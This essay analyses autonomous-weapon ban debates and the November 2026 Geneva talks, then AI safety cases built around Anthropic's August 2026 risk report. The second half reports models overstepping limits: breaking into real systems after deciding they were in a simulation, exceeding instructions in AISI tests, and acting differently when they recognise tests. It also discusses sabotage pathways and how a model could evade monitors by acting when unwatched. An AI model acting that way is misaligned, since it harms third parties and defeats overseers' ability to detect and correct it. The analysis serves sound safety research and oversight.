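The comparison with soldiers gives the ban's critics one of their best cases. Armies send frightened nineteen-year-olds into towns full of civilians without first measuring how often they fail. Some shoot at the wrong car, disobey orders or take revenge. The law bans certain acts and punishes those who commit them, but it doesn't ban infantry. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could do better, because a robot has no fear for its own life and can hold its fire while a target is uncertain. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating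 civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as the soldiers it replaced, banning it because nobody could explain its decisions would lead to more civilian deaths.

Other opponents of a ban say the law already covers the problem. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that existing humanitarian law can govern autonomous weapons and that a ban would be a mistake. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It also said that such weapons had big humanitarian advantages and that states should choose their own methods of human control.

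The claim about accuracy is a weaker argument against the ICRC than it looks, because someone has to show that the weapon is more accurate. Suppose human crews hit a civilian object in 6 of every 100 strikes, and trials in the same conditions show that an autonomous weapon does so in 3. Its users then know its failure rate and can predict its effects better than those of the crews. A ban on unpredictable weapons shouldn't cover it. Without such trials, nobody knows whether the weapon would spare civilians.

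The ICRC's proposal might still ban, if the word "explained" is read literally, a weapon whose effects users can predict very well but whose image-recognition software nobody can fully explain. An explanation helps people judge how the weapon will behave in untested conditions. But if testers have thoroughly covered the conditions of use, rejecting a more accurate weapon for lack of an explanation would be hard to justify to the civilians it might have spared.

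Thorough testing is harder in war than in medicine or on the road. The formula used for self-driving cars implies that an army would need about 300 trials without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that a weapon picks a civilian object less than once in 100 strikes. Those results apply only while conditions stay similar, and the enemy has a strong incentive to change them. The ICRC warns of hacking, false signals and other deception. An enemy who works out the target profile could put a decoy beside a hospital, and a perfectly repeatable weapon would attack the decoy every time.

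Weapons and soldiers also differ legally. The December 2025 text states that humanitarian law "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". A soldier has her own duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order. She may notice that the bus is now full of commuters or that the enemy is surrendering, and she can face trial if she shoots anyway. Her commander doesn't have to foresee every situation because she will be there to judge it too. With an autonomous weapon, no soldier is there to do that, so the commander has to foresee more. This justifies asking for more predictability from the weapon than from the soldier, even if both made the same number of mistakes.

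This reply is less persuasive when the weapon replaces a shell or a missile, because an artillery crew firing from 30 kilometres away can't see who is on the bus either. But the crew's commander chooses the place and time of the strike, while a drone that circles for a day may attack long after its commander's information is out of date.

Correlated errors are a further danger. A thousand drones with the same software could all mistake the same model of civilian lorry for a rocket launcher on the first morning of a war. Soldiers can also do wrong together, and whole units have committed massacres, but a thousand soldiers in different places are unlikely to all make that mistake on the same morning.

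The ICRC agrees that unpredictable weapons are already illegal, which makes the argument from existing law slightly awkward for it. It wants a treaty to spell out the rule and add specific limits. Landmines are its best precedent. The general ban on indiscriminate attacks applied to them too, but they still did terrible harm to civilians, and states moved from restricting anti-personnel mines to banning them completely. Austria adds that, without agreed rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Opponents of a treaty who sincerely believe that the law already forbids these weapons should have little reason to object to stating that rule clearly. They have better grounds for resisting duties that may go beyond existing law, such as traceability.

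### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Under the consensus rule, opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers was enough to block the proposal. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was sufficient.

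On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. Governments put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. The group is supposed to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework once it finishes drafting.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Two more years of drafting could still be useful, since delegates have not agreed on how predictable a weapon must be or who would have to prove it.

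Any member will be able to block a binding protocol again in 2028. Supporters could try to negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States and Russia never joined.

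## Safety cases for the most capable AI models

A commander can make an autonomous weapon's effects easier to predict by shortening its mission or sending it to an empty desert. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has few such options, because millions of people will give the model tasks that nobody at the company has thought of. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, must still address how the model will behave in those situations. Critics of predictability rules are right that this is hard, but their alternative of making companies pay for harm afterwards works badly if the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

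A developer can argue that its model is unable to do serious harm, that it is able but won't, or that people would stop it in time. The first argument doesn't depend on predicting the model's behaviour, but it gets weaker as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its capability thresholds, for automating AI research, was "becoming increasingly difficult". Its researcher Samuel Bowman had already warned in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that models could "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. Developers therefore depend more and more on the other two arguments.

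### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published a trial version of such an argument in 2025, after six months' work. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be very low but "not fully negligible". They called it a risk report because they estimated the risk rather than arguing that it fell below a limit set in advance.

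Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that the company uses only internally. Its main claim about misalignment is that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), the company defines misalignment as anything happening inside a model that could affect its output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles. Honest mistakes don't count, so the main claim wouldn't cover an agent that silenced a hotel's carbon monoxide alarm because it didn't know what the alarm was for.

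Anthropic separates misalignment it already knows about from two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so tests should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is

*p* × *h* × *u*

where *p* is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, *h* is the catastrophic harm to expect if it does and nobody intervenes, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Eight claims support the low rating.

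| Anthropic's claim | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight | Lack of a capability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | A prediction that misbehaviour will stay similar to what the company has seen |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | A prediction from tests and earlier models |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | A weaker prediction of the same kind, plus limited capability |
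| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Limits around the model, plus a prediction about how it would misbehave |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from pervasive misalignment | Limits around the model |
| 7. Anthropic has considered enough pathways to harm | The company's own foresight |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Predictions about people, and the difficulty of hiding it |

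The seventh claim refers to eight pathways, such as a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning a later model's training data or copying itself out of the company's computers. The list can't be complete, because people keep discovering new kinds of misbehaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four failures in models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, that add to those the team reported a year earlier. These failures are less serious than Anthropic's pathways.

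### Down to the evidence

Anthropic supports its third claim with four lines of evidence. Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave, the results were easy to spot. The training of the current models seems somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment, and an extensive assessment before release didn't find it. Each line of evidence alone supports a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" at most, but Anthropic concludes from all four together that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

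That step is reasonable if the four could go wrong independently. But they all depend heavily on the first claim, because a model that could evade oversight might have looked harmless in every test. Suppose, with invented figures, that if the first claim is true, pervasive misalignment has a 1 percent chance of existing and safeguards would miss half the harm. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 percent. If the first claim is false, the evidence is worth much less, so the figures might be 10 percent and 95 percent, which gives 9.5 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the first claim should then use

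0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9.5% = 1.4%

This is nearly three times the figure that applies if the claim holds, and about two-thirds of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that the claim is false. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first did.

Most of the evidence for the first claim concerns what the models do badly. In tests, they are poor at planning without writing down their reasoning, at leaving important things out of that reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing when to misbehave. In February, Anthropic made a similar argument about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, writing that the model's ability to deceive was too weak to invalidate the evidence.

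This argument from lack of capability also relies on a prediction about behaviour, because a test shows a model's limits only if the model tries. The argument isn't quite circular, since a model would already need some skill at deception to fake incompetence convincingly. If that skill grows gradually, testers should see it in weaker models first, but if it appears suddenly in a larger model, they may not. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its report.

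The fifth claim relies more on monitoring, and works as a chain. A model that caused catastrophic harm would probably have to try many times, some attempts would happen where monitors were watching, the monitors would catch at least one, and people would then act. If the model makes *k* attempts, a fraction *m* of them are monitored, and a monitor notices a fraction *d* of those, the chance of catching at least one is

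1 − (1 − *md*)ᵏ

If *m* is 60 percent and *d* is 50 percent, ten attempts give a 97 percent chance of detection, but a single attempt gives only 30 percent. Anthropic similarly wrote that the evidence in its 2025 pilot gave strong reassurance about harms that need long, reliable work without detection, but less about one-off actions. The formula also assumes that the model doesn't know where the monitors are. If the model can wait until nobody is watching, *m* is zero and more attempts don't raise the chance of detection.

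### What the incidents did to the argument

Shortly before the report came out, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The company found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company found the fourth, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

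The delay weakens any safety case that relies on noticing misbehaviour. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest case then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These cases occurred in test environments, where monitoring may have been weaker than in the company's everyday work. The huge later search also suggests that Anthropic can find such cases when it looks. But if an attack does permanent damage, finding it months later is too late to prevent that damage.

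The letter also quotes Anthropic's account of Mythos 5's reasoning in one of the cases. The model correctly worked out that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A list of forbidden acts would not have helped much here, because the model had already identified the act as an attack and its mistake was to think the environment was simulated.

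In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. The figure is a failure rate for one hacking challenge under those conditions, and nobody can convert it into a rate for ordinary use.

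Anthropic said the eight claims would justify a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. That was sensible, since a company that has just been surprised by its models should trust its predictions about them less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) repeated the "low" rating for a newer model in September. Outsiders would find it hard to check the new rating, though, because no plausible events in the next year would distinguish "low" from "very low".

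Limits around a model can fail too. The same risk report disclosed that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A filter is much easier to verify than a model's intentions, but someone still has to check that the filter is on.

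### Why good test results may not carry over

Engineers understand the physics of car crashes, so they can infer that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 kilometres an hour should also protect them at 60. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that nobody has a comparable theory for AI models, so a good score on a safety test guarantees little about how a model will behave in other situations.

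Researchers took 160 dangerous requests from a safety test based on regulations and company policies, and made 20 versions of each by slightly varying the instructions around it. Some versions differed only in capital letters or punctuation. They gave every version to 11 models, and another model judged whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the wording, and for one it varied by 20. One model refused to list methods of suicide when given one version of a request but listed them when given another.

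The models were small or medium-sized, and none was among the most capable even then, so the figures are weak evidence about Mythos 5. The gap between the best and worst of 20 scores also exaggerates the typical difference. When the researchers compared pairs of wordings, only about a quarter of the pairs differed by more than chance would explain. Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they say there is no reliable way to quantify the risk. A company can measure how often common failures occur by sampling real conversations and counting them. But a frontier safety case needs the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, which sampling can't supply.

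Under one proposal, regulators would rely on human oversight and audits of real outputs for high-risk applications, and on warnings to users for the rest. This approach suits a diagnostic tool, whose application is easy to classify by risk, better than a general model that Anthropic's own staff use for thousands of purposes.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the misalignment measured by Anthropic's usual tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at telling when it was being tested, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, which helped them audit it before release.

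If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3 percent. But if it recognised 950 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 50 are informative, and they support a limit of about 6 percent. The models in the break-ins had the opposite problem and did harm because they mistook reality for a test. A safety case therefore has to establish what a model treats as real before its test results mean much.

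Training a model to behave well may not solve the problem, because what it learns might not carry over to situations unlike those in training. For example, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI systems led to much the same scores on realistic chat and agent tests as training it on documents about badly behaved ones.

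More encouragingly, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a quite different test. Training them directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits. Good behaviour can therefore carry over to situations unlike the training, but a developer can't assume that it has, and the most obvious way to raise a test score may make the test less informative.

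### When the company can't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times its assets or a thousand times. The economist Steven Shavell described this in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem. It is the main difficulty with responding to such uncertain predictions by letting companies release their models and pay for any harm.

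Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million a year. A precaution costing $50 million a year would halve the chance, saving society an expected $250 million a year. But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year and the precaution saves it $5 million. Even under strict liability, it does better by skipping the precaution. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $100 billion to lose. Some AI companies are worth more than that, but the disaster that created the claims might also destroy much of their value.

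Money also can't bring back the dead, or recall a pathogen or a self-copying program once it has spread. Liability can compensate survivors, but for such harms it is useful mainly because it encourages care beforehand, and the judgment-proof problem weakens that incentive.

Rare disasters give companies little chance to learn from experience. A company with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year has a 99 percent chance of getting through a decade without one. If the true yearly chance were ten times higher, it would still have a 90 percent chance of doing so. The legal scholar Noam Kolt calls unexpected, extreme harms from AI "algorithmic black swans". He argues that market forces are unlikely to prevent them, because competition rewards speed and companies don't pay for harm spread across society. He wants regulators to try several strategies whose failures are unrelated, and to give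 worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analyses.

One good reply from supporters of liability is compulsory insurance, which adds the insurer's money to the company's. If the company in the example had to carry $50 billion of cover, and its premiums reflected its precautions, the precaution would save it and its insurer $30 million a year, six times as much as before but still less than the $50 million cost. The insurer would also ask for much the same evidence as a regulator would.

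In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy, in which courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something far worse. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every disaster. If each near miss cost the company $5 billion, its expected payments would be $500 million a year. That would equal the full expected harm, and the company could afford each payment. If the precaution halved both near misses and disasters, it would now save the company $250 million a year and be well worth buying.

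This solution is ingenious, but the court has to know that the ratio is about 100, which requires predicting behaviour. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damage will be constitutional, so a company would rarely have to pay more than about $9 million in punitive damages for a near miss that did $1 million of damage. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts were valuable to everyone, but a $5 billion penalty for each discovery might have deterred it from searching.

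The remaining objection is that demanding a safety case could block useful systems. If the model in the example were worth $2 billion a year to its users, society would gain from it despite an expected cost of $500 million. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 100, the expected cost would be $5 billion, more than the model is worth. A few years without a disaster wouldn't be enough for anyone to tell which case is the real one. Partial restrictions have drawbacks too. Anthropic's System Card says the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless requests. That is still a much smaller loss than withholding the model.

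### Does writing a safety case make people careless?

Nancy Leveson, a leading critic of safety cases, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that they invite confirmation bias. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and may stop when they have enough. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe.

The standard example is a British military Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger that the aircraft's recent safety case hadn't identified. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that people had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. Anthropic's argument that its earlier models showed no severe pervasive misalignment carries some of the same risk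 of relying on past performance, especially as its newer models can do things the earlier ones couldn't.

Defenders of safety cases reply that bias can affect any assessment, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them and rename them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who develop assurance methods, ask authors to record and address possible "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong. This comes close to what Leveson wants, but whether it works depends mostly on who looks for the defeaters and what they are allowed to see.

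Anthropic looks for some itself, and its report includes a review by Claude. Claude raised a useful concern about whether training had made the company's alignment tests less reliable, but a model may share the blind spots of the models it reviews. Outside reviewers are a better safeguard. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

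METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The second finding suggests that METR was not just trying to confirm the company's argument. This supports the defenders, provided that reviewers get the data and the right to publish.

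### What current rules ask for

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to large developers of the most powerful models. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish its framework, follow it or report incidents, but the law doesn't require developers to show that a model's risk is below any particular level.

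The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a safety case. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Before release, developers of the most capable models must explain why they consider the risks acceptable, what safety margins they have allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions their reasoning would no longer hold. That last requirement suits general-purpose models particularly well, because a developer can say which discoveries would undermine its argument even though it can't list everything its model will do. For example, evidence that a model can hide its reasoning would undermine Anthropic's argument.

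The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, calls for four layers of checks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

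| Rule | Main target | What it asks about the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Process and disclosure | An assessment of catastrophic risk, by the developer's own method |
| EU code | Process, including a reasoned case | A justification for accepting the risk, and when it would stop holding |
| White House accord | Process | Monitoring of alignment, and models that don't hack systems in unintended ways |

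None of the three requires repeatability. The accord's clause on hacking comes closest to requiring bounded behaviour, and it follows directly from the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. None of them requires companies to compensate victims, so compensation still depends on ordinary liability law.

The six companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor could have told Anthropic that its bioweapon filters were off, because auditors can check whether a control is on. But there is no settled method for judging whether a model is likely to sabotage research next year. Auditors also have a commercial reason to be agreeable. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), whose writer's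 own firm could profit from the work, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, because otherwise careless auditors will undercut those who do the job properly.
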